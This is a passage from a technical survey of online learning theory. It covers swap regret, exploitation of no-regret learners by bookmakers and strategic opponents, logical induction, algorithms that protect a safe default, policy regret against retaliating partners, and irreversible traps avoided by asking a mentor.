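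### Faster methods for very many actions

Blum and Mansour asked whether a learner could achieve low swap regret in fewer rounds than it has actions. Two groups independently found that it can: Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, and Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*. Dagan and colleagues' algorithm, TreeSwap, arranges ordinary no-regret learners in d layers:

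- The learner in the top layer divides the whole run into M long blocks and keeps the same recommendation throughout each block.
- Within each of these blocks, a new learner in the next layer does the same with M shorter blocks. This continues down to the bottom layer, where the recommendation changes every round.
- In each round, TreeSwap picks one of the d layers at random and follows its current recommendation.

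At best, a replacement rule replaces each recommendation with the best fixed action for its block. The learner one layer down does nearly as well as that action because it has no regret. So in each layer, a rule can gain at most about the difference between the next layer's payoff and that layer's payoff. Nearly all the terms cancel when these differences are summed over the layers. After M^d rounds, average swap regret is therefore at most 1/d plus the average external regret of a single learner. The number of actions, N, matters only through M, which grows like ln N.

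Because of the exponent, TreeSwap is useful only when there are very many actions and the regret target is loose. If payoffs are between 0 and 1 and the target is an average swap regret of 0.5, TreeSwap with three layers reaches it in about 52 million rounds for a billion actions, while Blum and Mansour's method takes about 330 billion. With 1,000 actions, TreeSwap takes about 2 million rounds and the older method only about 110,000. For a target of 0.1 with 1,000 actions, TreeSwap's guarantee requires about 10^49 rounds, however many layers it uses.

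The speed-up also depends on calculating swap regret from the learner's probabilities. If one calculates it from the actions the learner draws, Blum and Mansour's lower bound still applies.

Both groups proved that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off. In Peng and Rubinstein's version, someone who chooses the payoffs before the game starts can force total swap regret of at least order T/ln T or about √(NT), whichever is smaller. To reduce average swap regret to r, a learner therefore needs either close to N/r² rounds or a number of rounds that grows exponentially in 1/r.

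Since then, researchers have made progress mostly by assuming more about the problem. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) considers menus in which only a small, unknown set of r actions matters, and gives an algorithm whose swap regret is of order √(T r³ ln r), whatever the total number of actions. If 10 actions out of a million matter, this algorithm needs about 6,000 times fewer rounds than Blum and Mansour's method to reach the same average swap regret, ignoring constants. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) considers a learner that picks a number from an interval and suffers a loss that is convex in that number. Its algorithm has swap regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, where the best earlier bound was T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, this lowers the bound from roughly 10,000 to roughly 1,000.

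### Exponential weights as a dominated choice of algorithm

Choosing an algorithm is itself a decision, so one can ask whether some algorithms are dominated by others. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, compared algorithms under these assumptions:

- The learner knows its own payoffs but not the opponent's.
- It commits to an algorithm, which the opponent can see.
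- The opponent then plays whatever sequence of strategies earns it the most over the whole game.
- Differences that grow more slowly than T do not count.

One algorithm dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much whatever the opponent's payoffs are, and more by an amount proportional to the horizon T for some of them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found large classes of games in which a wide family of popular algorithms, including exponential weights, is dominated. These algorithms choose the best past performer after adding a smoothing term. In such a game, a designer who gives some probability to every range of opponents' payoffs should expect to earn more with the dominating algorithm over a long enough horizon.

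Algorithms with vanishing swap regret are never dominated. To prove this, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe each algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run joint frequencies of play that an opponent can bring about. The opponent picks the one it prefers, and that choice also determines the learner's payoff. All algorithms with vanishing swap regret have the same menu, and the menu of every other no-regret algorithm includes everything on it and possibly more.

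A larger menu can be better for the learner, because the opponent may pick an extra item that suits both of them. There are infinitely many undominated algorithms, and the one that dominates exponential weights is often not a swap-regret algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also cite work on contracts in which both sides earn more when the learner uses an exploitable algorithm. So their result rules out exponential weights in some games but does not show which algorithm to use instead. It also matters little for a learner whose opponent cannot see the algorithm or does not plan ahead.

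Less regret does not always mean more payoff, either, because an opponent that is itself learning will respond to what the learner does. Brown and colleagues asked whether two players who both have low swap regret would want to stay that way. In almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomizes, at least one of them would not. That player could earn more, by an amount proportional to T, by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round and letting the other learn to best-respond. (Rock-paper-scissors with ordinary payoffs is an exception, because announcing a strategy gains nothing in a zero-sum game.)

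Brown and colleagues also found games in which a player facing an opponent with low swap regret does at least as well with only low external regret as with low swap regret, and sometimes better. This holds whichever algorithms the players use. Low swap regret rules out some patterns of play that low external regret allows, and those may be the ones that give the player the highest payoffs.

A player must find its Stackelberg strategy before it can exploit a commitment, and this can be easier when the other player has low swap regret. In one of Brown and colleagues' games, a player with M actions who does not know the other's payoffs can find its Stackelberg strategy in a number of rounds polynomial in M if the other has low swap regret. If the other is a mean-based learner, the number of rounds needed is exponential in M.

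### Private information and several stages

The Stackelberg limit depends on sorting rounds by the learner's action. But in a game with private information, such as an auction, the learner chooses a plan that assigns an action to each thing it might know. Mansour and colleagues give a simple game in which an opponent can still exploit a player who runs a separate low-swap-regret learner for each piece of private information.

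Treating every complete plan as a single action would restore the protection, but there are far too many plans. A buyer with ten actions and ten possible values has 10 billion. Games with several stages, such as poker, also have too many, because a plan covers every situation that might arise. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) proves that in such games no learner can guarantee average swap regret below r in a number of rounds polynomial in both 1/r and the size of the game. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) applies the same lower bound to learners that choose combinations of items and see only the payoff of their chosen combination.

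A weaker condition might also prevent exploitation, but it is not obvious how to define one. Suppose a buyer with two possible values buys half the time at each. The buyer could be tossing a coin between "always buy" and "never buy", or between "buy only at the low value" and "buy only at the high value". Both descriptions give the same behavior at each value, but a rule that replaces whole plans may affect them differently. Mansour and colleagues proposed polytope swap regret, which uses the description most favorable to the learner in each round. They proved that keeping it low holds the opponent to its Stackelberg value. They also showed that low linear swap regret, which considers only rules that have the same effect under every description, is necessary but not sufficient.

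Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, which they call profile swap regret. The calculation starts from the average record of joint play:

1. Split the record into weighted pieces, each consisting of one strategy for the learner and one for the opponent.
2. Work out how much the learner would gain if it replaced its strategy in each piece with a best reply to the opponent's.
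3. Choose the split that makes the total gain as small as possible.

Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and keeps profile swap regret to order √T. An opponent can then earn at most order √(dT) more than its Stackelberg value over the whole game, where d measures the size of the game. Calculating profile swap regret from a given record is NP-hard, even though the algorithm can keep it low efficiently.

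This result requires the learner to see the opponent's actions. For a learner that sees only what its own choices would have earned, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that low polytope swap regret is the right condition for preventing exploitation, but nobody has found an efficient way to guarantee it in general. Efficient algorithms do exist for linear swap regret, although keeping it low does not prevent exploitation. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) improved on those algorithms and proved a lower bound of order d√T, where d is the dimension of the learner's strategies.

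### Several learners facing one opponent

With two or more learners, low swap regret for each learner may not prevent the opponent from profiting. Sorting the rounds by the learners' joint action no longer works, because each learner's guarantee covers only its own action, averaged over what the other learners did. In the rounds that share a joint action, that action need not be an equilibrium response to the opponent.

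*Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that an opponent facing two learners can do worse than in any Nash equilibrium between them. The learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on (Top, Left) or (Bottom, Right), and nothing otherwise. The third player, who has only one action, earns 1 if the learners play (Top, Right), loses 1 if they play (Bottom, Left) and earns 0 if they coordinate. In every Nash equilibrium between the learners, the third player averages 0. But D'Andrea constructs two algorithms with vanishing swap regret that cycle through (Top, Left), (Bottom, Right) and (Bottom, Left) forever, so the third player loses an average of 1/3 per round. This cycle is a correlated equilibrium between the learners.

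Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, showed that the opponent can also benefit. They give the example of sellers on an online marketplace. Even if every seller's algorithm has vanishing swap regret, the marketplace's owner may earn more by changing its strategy over time than by keeping to any fixed one. The sellers could prevent this by sharing private random numbers and acting as a single learner, but competitors may not trust each other enough to do so, and regulators often restrict what they may share.

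Collina and colleagues constructed algorithms that protect the sellers without shared randomness, as long as every seller takes part and knows the others' payoffs. In every round, the sellers compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game, which is intractable in general. Collina and colleagues also proved that, under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithms can give several learners both low external regret and joint protection in every game.

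## A bettor that may decline: how total losses grow while average regret vanishes

Low swap regret gives little protection against an opponent that offers bad bets. When the learner can only accept or decline, swap regret is at most about twice external regret, and both may grow like √T. A bookmaker's total profit can therefore grow without limit as it keeps selling such a learner packages of bets that are certain to lose, which an expected utility maximizer would never buy.

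A no-regret learner's losses can be unbounded in two other senses as well, but coherent agents share both of those.

### Losses that a coherent agent would share

Regret compares the learner with the best fixed action, which may also do badly. Suppose a contract requires a company to ship goods every day by one of two routes, and each route loses $1,000 a day. After a year the company has lost $365,000, but its regret is zero. An expected utility maximizer bound by the same contract would have lost as much.

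Regret can also be high when the agent has made no mistake. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a safe option that pays 1/2 and another that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. A program that does not randomize earns the most, 1/2 per round, by always choosing the safe option. But the other option would then have paid 1 every time, so regret grows by 1/2 per round. A program with a private source of randomness can avoid this growth in regret, but Oesterheld and his coauthors find it implausible that rationality should require randomizing.

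Total regret also grows for agents whose beliefs are correct. Let a learner bet on heads or tails in each of T tosses of a fair coin, winning or losing 1 each time. Whatever it does, its expected payoff is 0. The best fixed bet in hindsight earns the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails, which averages about

√(2T/π) ≈ 0.8√T

Every learner therefore has an expected regret of about 8 after 100 tosses, 80 after 10,000 and 800 after a million. This includes an agent that knows the coin is fair, whether or not it can decline bets. The regret arises because one side comes up more often by chance, and the benchmark is the result of betting on that side every time, chosen in hindsight.

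With payoffs between −1 and 1, exponential weights guarantees regret of at most about 1.18√T, so no algorithm could improve on it by much here. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) cites a lower bound of order √(T ln N) for N actions, which holds even when the learner knows the probabilities. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) also describes the exponential weights guarantee as the best possible up to constant factors.

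### Selling a learner a sure loss

Now suppose a bookmaker sells the two bets of a Dutch book, on a statement and on its negation, as a single package that always pays $1. In round t the package costs

1 + 0.27/√t dollars

which is $1.27 in round 1, about $1.03 in round 100 and less than $1.003 in round 10,000. The learner can accept or decline. It uses exponential weights with a learning rate of √(8 ln 2 / t), or about 2.35/√t, because it does not know how long the game will last.

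1. Before round t, accepting trails declining by 0.27 × (1 + 1/√2 + ... + 1/√(t − 1)), which is close to 0.54√t.
2. Multiplying this by the learning rate gives about 1.27. The √t cancels, so the result is nearly the same in every round once t is large.
3. The learner therefore goes on accepting with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.27)), or about 22 percent.
4. Its expected loss in round t is about 0.22 × 0.27/√t, or 0.059/√t. Summed over T rounds, this is about 0.12√T.

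The exact sums are slightly higher, mostly because the learner accepts more often in the early rounds:

| Rounds | Packages accepted | Total loss | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | $1.40 | $0.014 |
| 10,000 | 2,220 | $12.20 | $0.0012 |
| 1,000,000 | 219,000 | $119 | $0.00012 |

Always declining would have lost nothing, so the learner's total loss equals its external regret. The average loss per round goes to zero, as the no-regret guarantee requires, but the total grows without limit. A bettor who starts with $100 would on average have lost it all after about 700,000 rounds.

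The bookmaker has to keep lowering the price. If every package lost the same amount, the learner would nearly stop buying after a limited total loss, as it did with a fixed gap between two actions. If the loss is c/√t, the total is about

2c√T / (1 + exp(4.71c))

A higher c earns more per sale but makes the learner buy less often, and total earnings are highest at c ≈ 0.27. The algorithm's regret guarantee, about 0.88√T at this learning rate, would allow a loss more than seven times as large as the learner's loss at that c.

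A bookmaker who knows when the game will end can do better by waiting. Suppose the packages are fair until the last 3,000 of a million rounds and then cost the learner $2 each. When the losses start, accepting and declining have the same record, and the learning rate is so low that the learner needs hundreds of losses to change its behavior, so it loses about $294 in total.

These purchases are harder to defend than those of the buyer that overpaid in repeated auctions, whose bids fit a mistaken belief about future prices. Here the bettor can see the price before it buys, and the package pays $1 whatever happens, so no belief about the statement justifies paying more than $1. Exponential weights accepts because its choice depends only on past totals, not on the price offered.

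### Three standards for avoiding exploitation

A bettor can detect this particular trick by adding up two prices. Other sure losses are harder to spot. If the bets concern mathematical claims, a package may lose for certain because of a theorem that only the bookmaker has proved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, note, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, that avoiding every Dutch book would therefore require an agent to know all logical truths. They propose a weaker standard that a computer program can meet, which they define with the following terms:

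- A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one per day, that gives every logical sentence a price between 0 and 1. The prices represent a reasoner's probabilities. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
- A deductive process is a computable, growing list of the sentences proved by each day.
- A trader has a strategy for each day that sets how many shares to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. The trader is efficient if a program can produce the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.
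- A trader exploits the market if its net worth stays above some fixed floor but has no ceiling. This counts its net worth on every day, under every assignment of truth values that is logically consistent with what the deductive process has proved by then.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader can lose only what it spends before the proof appears. After that it gains 50 cents a day with no further risk, so it exploits the market.

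A market that behaved like the bookmaker's customer would also fail. Suppose the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 + 0.06/√n on day n. A trader who sells one share of each every day risks nothing and makes about 0.12√n dollars by day n, a total that grows without limit. Even an excess of 1/n² would be too large, because a trader could sell n² shares of each on day n and make $1 a day.

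The three standards differ in how much riskless profit they let a bookmaker make:

| Standard | Riskless profit allowed |
|---|---|
| Coherence | None |
| Logical induction | A limited total for any efficient strategy, with no limit for strategies that take too long to compute |
| No-regret | Any total that grows more slowly than T |

The limit on a trader's winnings in logical induction can be very high. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a market by listing all efficient traders and combining them into one firm. The kth trader on the list, with a budget of b dollars, gets a weight of 2^−(k+b). On day n, the algorithm sets prices at which the firm's new trades gain at most 2^−n dollars however the sentences turn out, so the firm never makes more than $1 in total. The other traders' weighted losses add up to at most $2, so the kth trader could make up to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars before weighting.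 For the 20th trader with a budget of $1, that is about $6.3 million.

The criterion also does not cover traders who must risk larger and larger sums to profit. And it gives no useful date by which the reasoner's beliefs become good. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable function can bound how long the price of each provable sentence takes to come within a given margin of $1 and stay there. With such a function, a program could decide which sentences are provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that is still too low after the date the function gives. No program can decide this for theories strong enough to describe computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a particular task.

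Logical induction covers beliefs but not decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues extend the approach to an agent that chooses among options. In each round, their algorithm holds an auction among hypotheses that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The highest bidder pays what it promised and keeps the reward the agent gets, so a hypothesis that overpromises runs out of money. They prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option with a guaranteed payoff in every round, its average reward eventually reaches at least the average of those guarantees. They describe this as immunity to schemes that extract money. But for a bettor that may decline, the theorem guarantees only that the average loss vanishes, which is the same as the no-regret standard.

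That can also take a very long time. The algorithm gives each hypothesis a small allowance so that every one gets a chance, for example 1/(n i²) to hypothesis i in round n. Suppose declining counts as a reward of 1/2, and "decline and expect 1/2" is the tenth hypothesis on the list. With no other income, that hypothesis needs about 3 × 10^21 rounds to accumulate enough to bid the full 1/2.

### Protecting the option to decline

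A bettor can get a much stronger guarantee by choosing a safe default in advance, such as declining every bet. Regret relative to that default, which can be one action or a fixed mixture of actions, can stay below a constant. The coin-flip result does not rule this out, because it concerns regret relative to the action that turns out best.

Standard algorithms do not achieve this. Even-Dar and colleagues give an example in which two actions alternate, one gaining 1 while the other gains 0. Over T rounds, each action gains T/2, as would a coin flip between them. Exponential weights gains less because after each round it shifts slightly toward the action that just gained 1, and the other action gains next. With the best fixed learning rate η, it falls short by about ηT/8, the second term of the regret bound, which is about 29 over 10,000 rounds.

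Lowering the learning rate reduces this loss but makes the algorithm slower to find a good action. Even-Dar and colleagues proved that the trade-off is unavoidable for any algorithm that, with two actions and payoffs of 0 or 1, chooses its probabilities only from the difference between the actions' totals:

1. Let action 1 pay 1 and action 2 pay 0 in every round. Say the learner, which starts at a probability of at most 1/2, takes ρ rounds to play action 1 with probability 2/3. Its regret to the best action is then at least about ρ/3.
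2. Its probability has risen by at least 1/6 over these rounds, so in some single round it rose by at least 1/(6ρ).
3. Now start again, but once the lead reaches the point where that jump occurs, let the actions take turns paying. The learner moves back and forth across the jump, each time in the wrong direction, and loses at least 1/(6ρ) in every two rounds compared with a coin flip.
4. Finish by letting action 2 catch up, so that both actions have the same total. The learner's regret to the coin flip is then of order T/ρ.

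The product of the two regrets is of order T and does not depend on ρ. For example, over a million rounds, exponential weights with a learning rate of T^(−3/4) keeps its regret to the average of two actions below 4, but the bound on its regret to the best action rises from 589 to about 22,000.

Their own algorithm, Phased Aggression, avoids this trade-off by also tracking the default's performance. It needs an ordinary no-regret algorithm whose regret is at most R over the whole game.

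1. At first, it follows the ordinary algorithm with probability 1/R and the default otherwise.
2. When the best action's lead over the default since the start of the phase reaches 2R, it restarts the ordinary algorithm and doubles the probability of following it.
3. It repeats this until it follows the ordinary algorithm all the time.

The learner's regret to the default never exceeds 1. In the first phase, the ordinary algorithm can fall at most R behind the default, and the learner follows it with probability 1/R, so the learner can lose at most 1. If the phase ends, the best action is 2R ahead of the default and the ordinary algorithm is at least R ahead, so the learner has gained at least 1. In the second phase, the learner can lose at most 2, and it gains at least 2 if the phase ends. In the third, it can lose at most 4, and so on. In each phase, the learner can therefore lose at most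 1 more than it gained in the earlier phases.

Phased Aggression nearly eliminates the bookmaker's profit. The learner that lost $12.20 over 10,000 rounds has a regret bound of about 88. If it runs inside Phased Aggression with declining as the default, accepting never has a better total payoff than declining, so the first phase never ends. The learner follows its old rule only one time in 88 and loses about 14 cents. The bookmaker could not take more than $1 from it on average with any other scheme, however long the game. The learner still accepts some sure losses, so it is not coherent, but its total loss is now bounded, with a much lower limit than logical induction provides.

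The drawback is that the learner is slow to accept good bets. Suppose every package instead gained the bettor 10 cents. Exponential weights would earn about $997 over 10,000 rounds. Phased Aggression would accept about 1 percent of the time for the first 1,770 rounds and about 2 percent of the time for a similar number after that, and would earn only about $100 over the same 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, it would earn about 85 percent of the possible $100,000. In general, Phased Aggression's regret to the best action is at most 2R(log₂ R + 1), or about 1,300 for R = 88.

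Some of this tradeoff is unavoidable. Even-Dar and colleagues proved that any algorithm whose regret to the best action is of order √T must, on some sequence, have regret of order √T to the average. An algorithm with constant regret to the default must therefore let its regret to the best action exceed √T by at least a slowly growing factor. The learner also cannot guarantee constant regret to every default at once. If one default always plays action 1 and another always plays action 2, constant regret to both would mean constant regret to the best action, which the coin-flip bound rules out.

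### Later versions and what they require

Even-Dar and colleagues also describe D-Prod, which needs no restarts. It starts with almost all its weight on the default and raises another action's weight only when that action does better than the default. Kapralov and Panigrahy later tightened the trade-off in *Prediction strategies without loss* (2010).

These methods can still be slow when one action is reliably better than the rest. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm that protects a default and learns faster in such cases. It estimates its own regret as it runs and doubles the estimate when necessary, so it needs neither a regret bound nor the horizon in advance. Its regret is of order (ln N)(log T)²/Δ if payoffs are independent draws and the best action leads by Δ on average, and of order √(T ln N) (log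 T)² in less favorable conditions.

Its abstract describes the regret to the default as constant up to logarithmic factors. The bound is of order (log T)², which is about 190 after a million rounds, before constant factors. Exponential weights lost only $119 to the bookmaker over the same period, so the new guarantee becomes useful only in much longer games. The proof also assumes that the opponent's behavior doesn't depend too strongly on earlier rounds. The bookmaker's price schedule satisfies this condition because it is fixed in advance, but an opponent that reacts sharply to the learner might not.

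A bettor that can vary its stakes can also limit its losses by starting small and raising them only out of winnings. *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Unconstrained Linear Optimization* (2013) works out how much such a bettor can expect to gain. If G is the number of heads minus the number of tails in T tosses, one strategy ends with a profit of about

exp(G/√T) − 1.65

so it never loses more than 1.65. Over 10,000 tosses it earns about 5.70 if 51 percent come up heads and about 22,000 if 55 percent do. Staking 1 on heads every time would earn 200 and 1,000 in those cases, but could lose 10,000. The paper shows that no strategy with a constant limit on its losses can guarantee exp(G/T^α) for any α below 1/2. The bettor therefore has to forgo most of the gain from a small edge, one that produces a lead not much larger than chance would.

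All these methods assume that the bettor learns what each declined bet would have paid. If it sees only the results of bets it accepts, it must risk money to find out whether a bet is good. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 proof by Tor Lattimore that in this case no algorithm can keep regret to a single default action constant and still have vanishing average regret to all the others. So such a bettor cannot both keep its total losses under a fixed limit and be sure of learning to accept good bets.

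Müller and colleagues found that the protection is possible if the default plays every action with probability at least δ, because the learner then gets information about every action while following the default. Regret to the default is at most 1, and regret to the best action is of order √T/δ, up to logarithmic factors. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the default can be to play each action with probability 1/3, which has an expected payoff of zero against any opponent. The learner's expected loss over the whole game is then at most 1, and it can still win an amount proportional to T from an opponent that plays rock too often.

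## A partner that retaliates and a mistake that cannot be undone

The bookmaker's prices did not depend on what the bettor had done before, so regret measured what the bettor could have saved by declining. When a learner's actions change how others treat it later, it can have zero regret and still give up most of what it could have earned.

The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose the learner's partner plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in round 1 and then copying the learner's previous move.

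Over T rounds, a learner that always defects earns 5 in round 1 and 1 in every later round, for a total of T + 4. One that always cooperates earns 3T. For 1,000 rounds, the totals are 1,004 and 3,000. But external regret holds the partner's moves fixed. The defector's partner cooperated once and then defected 999 times, and against those moves constant cooperation would have earned only 3, so the defector's external regret is zero. The cooperator's is 2,000, because constant defection would have earned 5,000 against a partner that cooperated in every round.

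Every no-regret learner earns close to what the defector earns. Whatever the partner does, cooperating earns at least 1 less than defecting in that round, so a learner that cooperates k times has external regret of at least k. Each cooperation brings at most one cooperative reply, so the learner's total is at most T + 3k + 4. Over 10,000 rounds with these payoffs, exponential weights has an expected regret of at most about 294, so it earns at most about 10,900 on average, compared with 30,000 for constant cooperation. Low swap regret would not help, because replacing cooperation with defection also counts as a gain under swap regret.

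Defection strictly dominates cooperation in a single round, so deleting the dominated action, a simple fix for other learners, would guarantee the bad outcome here. But playing a dominated action is clearly a mistake only if it has no effect on later rounds, and here cooperating affects how the partner plays next. An expected utility maximizer who expected tit-for-tat would cooperate until the last round and earn 3T + 2. The mistake is to compare the learner with an alternative in which the partner never reacts.

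### Counting the partner's reaction

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a different comparison. Let the payoff in round t depend on everything the learner has done so far, and write it as uₜ(a₁, ..., aₜ). External regret compares the learner's total with

maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a₁, ..., aₜ₋₁, a)

Here the opponent reacts to the learner's real past while the learner somehow plays a instead. Policy regret lets the opponent react to the alternative:

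Policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a, ..., a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, ..., aₜ)

Over 1,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, constant defection has a policy regret of 1,996 and constant cooperation has none, so the two measures rank these strategies in opposite orders. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) takes up the question of whether low policy regret implies low external regret. Against tit-for-tat it cannot, since the limit on the learner's total implies that

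policy regret + 3 × external regret ≥ 2T − 4

Arora and colleagues also point out that a learner can reduce external regret by making its alternatives worse. If one action always provokes the opponent into making every action worthless in the next round, a learner that keeps choosing that action has almost no external regret.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that reacts only to the learner's first move. The opponent picks an action that the learner has some probability p > 0 of playing first. If the learner starts with that action, every later payoff is 0. Otherwise, every later payoff is 1. Playing any other action throughout would have earned 1 in every later round, so the learner's expected policy regret is about pT. Its external regret is zero because all actions have the same payoff within each round.

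A partner that retaliates permanently creates the same difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the partner either always cooperates or cooperates until the learner first defects and then defects forever. The learner can tell these partners apart only by defecting. If it first defects in round s, it loses 2(s − 1) against the unconditional cooperator compared with constant defection. Against the retaliating partner, it loses at least 2(T − s) − 2 compared with constant cooperation. These losses add up to at least 2T − 4, so every learner has a policy regret of at least T − 2 against one of the two partners.

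An opponent with unlimited memory can also harm a learner that makes no irreversible mistake. It can simulate Exp3, the version of exponential weights for a learner that sees only its own payoffs, and give each action a loss equal to the probability Exp3 currently assigns it. Exp3 then drifts toward equal probabilities and keeps losing. A learner that repeated one action would soon lose almost nothing, because the simulated probability of that action would shrink.

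### Partners with short memories

Low policy regret is possible if the opponent reacts only to the learner's last m moves, as tit-for-tat does with m = 1. Arora and colleagues' method wraps an ordinary algorithm that needs to see only its own payoffs:

1. Divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m.
2. At the start of each block, let the algorithm choose an action, and play it throughout the block.
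3. At the end, give the algorithm the average payoff from the block, as if the block had been a single round.

After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent reacts as though the learner had always played the action it repeats in that block. With blocks of ten rounds against tit-for-tat, cooperation averages 3 if the previous block was also cooperative and 2.7 if not. Defection averages 1.4 after a cooperative block and 1 after a block of defection, so cooperation now correctly looks better. The learner must judge by what it earned, because a calculation that held the opponent's moves fixed would still favor defection.

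If the ordinary algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), for payoffs between 0 and 1, the new algorithm's policy regret is at most

τ R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

The first term reflects having fewer decisions to learn from, and the second covers the rounds in which the opponent is still reacting to the previous block. When R grows like √J, the best block length is of order T^(1/3) and policy regret grows like T^(2/3). With Exp3 and blocks of 47 rounds, a learner facing tit-for-tat for a million rounds would average a payoff of at least about 2.79 per round, but over 1,000 rounds the bound guarantees nothing useful.

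*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses a similar condition for games with hidden information. The opponent responds to the learner's last m policies, so its response stops changing once the learner has kept the same policy for m episodes.

The idea of committing to a strategy long enough to see its effects is older than policy regret. *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment?* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) studied learners that choose among experts, meaning whole strategies for playing the game. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (Farias and Megiddo, 2004) gave a general method that in the long run does as well as the best available expert, under a suitable definition of an expert's value. According to Arora and colleagues, the analysis in their later *Combining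 expert advice in reactive environments* assumes that a learner can discover an action's true value at any point by repeating it for long enough. This assumption holds for tit-for-tat but not for the grudge-holder.

Constant actions are also a narrow benchmark, since the best response to some partners is a strategy that reacts to their play. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) compares the learner with strategies that may depend on the history of play. Under this measure, two players who use tit-for-tat have vanishing average regret, although their external regret grows in proportion to T.

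This benchmark is harder to meet. Liu and colleagues proved that no learner can meet it in general unless the benchmark strategy changes slowly and both it and the opponent have imperfect memories. Limiting memory to the last round is not enough, because players can encode information about earlier rounds in their moves. Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of old rounds to fade exponentially. Their simplest efficient algorithm, which considers deviations in one round at a time, needs a very strong form of this condition. With two players, the partner can copy the learner's last move with a probability of at most 8/15, so it barely retaliates. Another of their algorithms can handle tit-for-tat with occasional random moves, but it requires opponents to have a fixed memory length, change their strategies slowly, and always give every action some minimum probability.

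COMPASS-Hedge, the algorithm that protects a safe default, depends on a different restriction. Hu and colleagues let the opponent respond to the entire history of play but require the total effect of that history on payoffs to be at most of order √T. Tit-for-tat responds only to the previous move, but it responds fully in every round, so it exceeds this limit. Pricing software that has learned to answer every price cut with its own cut would also exceed it.

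### Traps

A learner that defects against tit-for-tat can restore cooperation by cooperating again, but other mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to a high payoff forever, the other leads to a low payoff forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

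Let the two payoffs be 1 and 0, and consider two worlds that differ only in which action is the trap. The learner has no evidence when it first chooses, so it makes its first choice with the same probabilities in both worlds. In at least one of them, it therefore enters the trap with probability at least 1/2 and loses at least T/2 on average compared with a policy that knows which action is the trap. More rounds do not help, because the learner cannot leave the trap.

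Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake, or that someone periodically resets it. Some researchers instead compare the learner only with the best policy from whatever state it has reached. By that standard, a learner in Hell performs optimally, because all its actions now give the same reward.

A Bayesian can't identify the trap either, but it can weigh the risk. Suppose a safe action pays 0.6 per round, and an untried action leads to 1 forever with probability q and to 0 forever otherwise. Over a long horizon, a Bayesian that maximizes expected utility tries the new action only if q is above 0.6. If q is 0.5, it stays with the safe action. An agent that knew the truth would average 0.8, so the Bayesian's expected regret grows by 0.2 per round without end. Yet no agent with the same information could do better on average. A learner designed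 to have no regret whenever mistakes are recoverable must eventually try the new action, and would average only 0.5.

The Bayesian's advantage depends on its prior. If it believes that q is 0.9 when only one such action in ten is safe, it will try the new action and average 0.1 instead of 0.6.

### Asking for help

A learner could avoid the trap by asking someone who knows where it is. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let an agent ask a mentor what the mentor would do in the current situation. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. The agent never sees these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

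Vanishing average regret would be useless here. If an agent runs a 1 percent risk in each of 10,000 rounds, its chance of surviving them all is about 2 in 10^44. The total regret must therefore go to zero as the horizon grows, while the share of rounds in which the agent makes queries also goes to zero.

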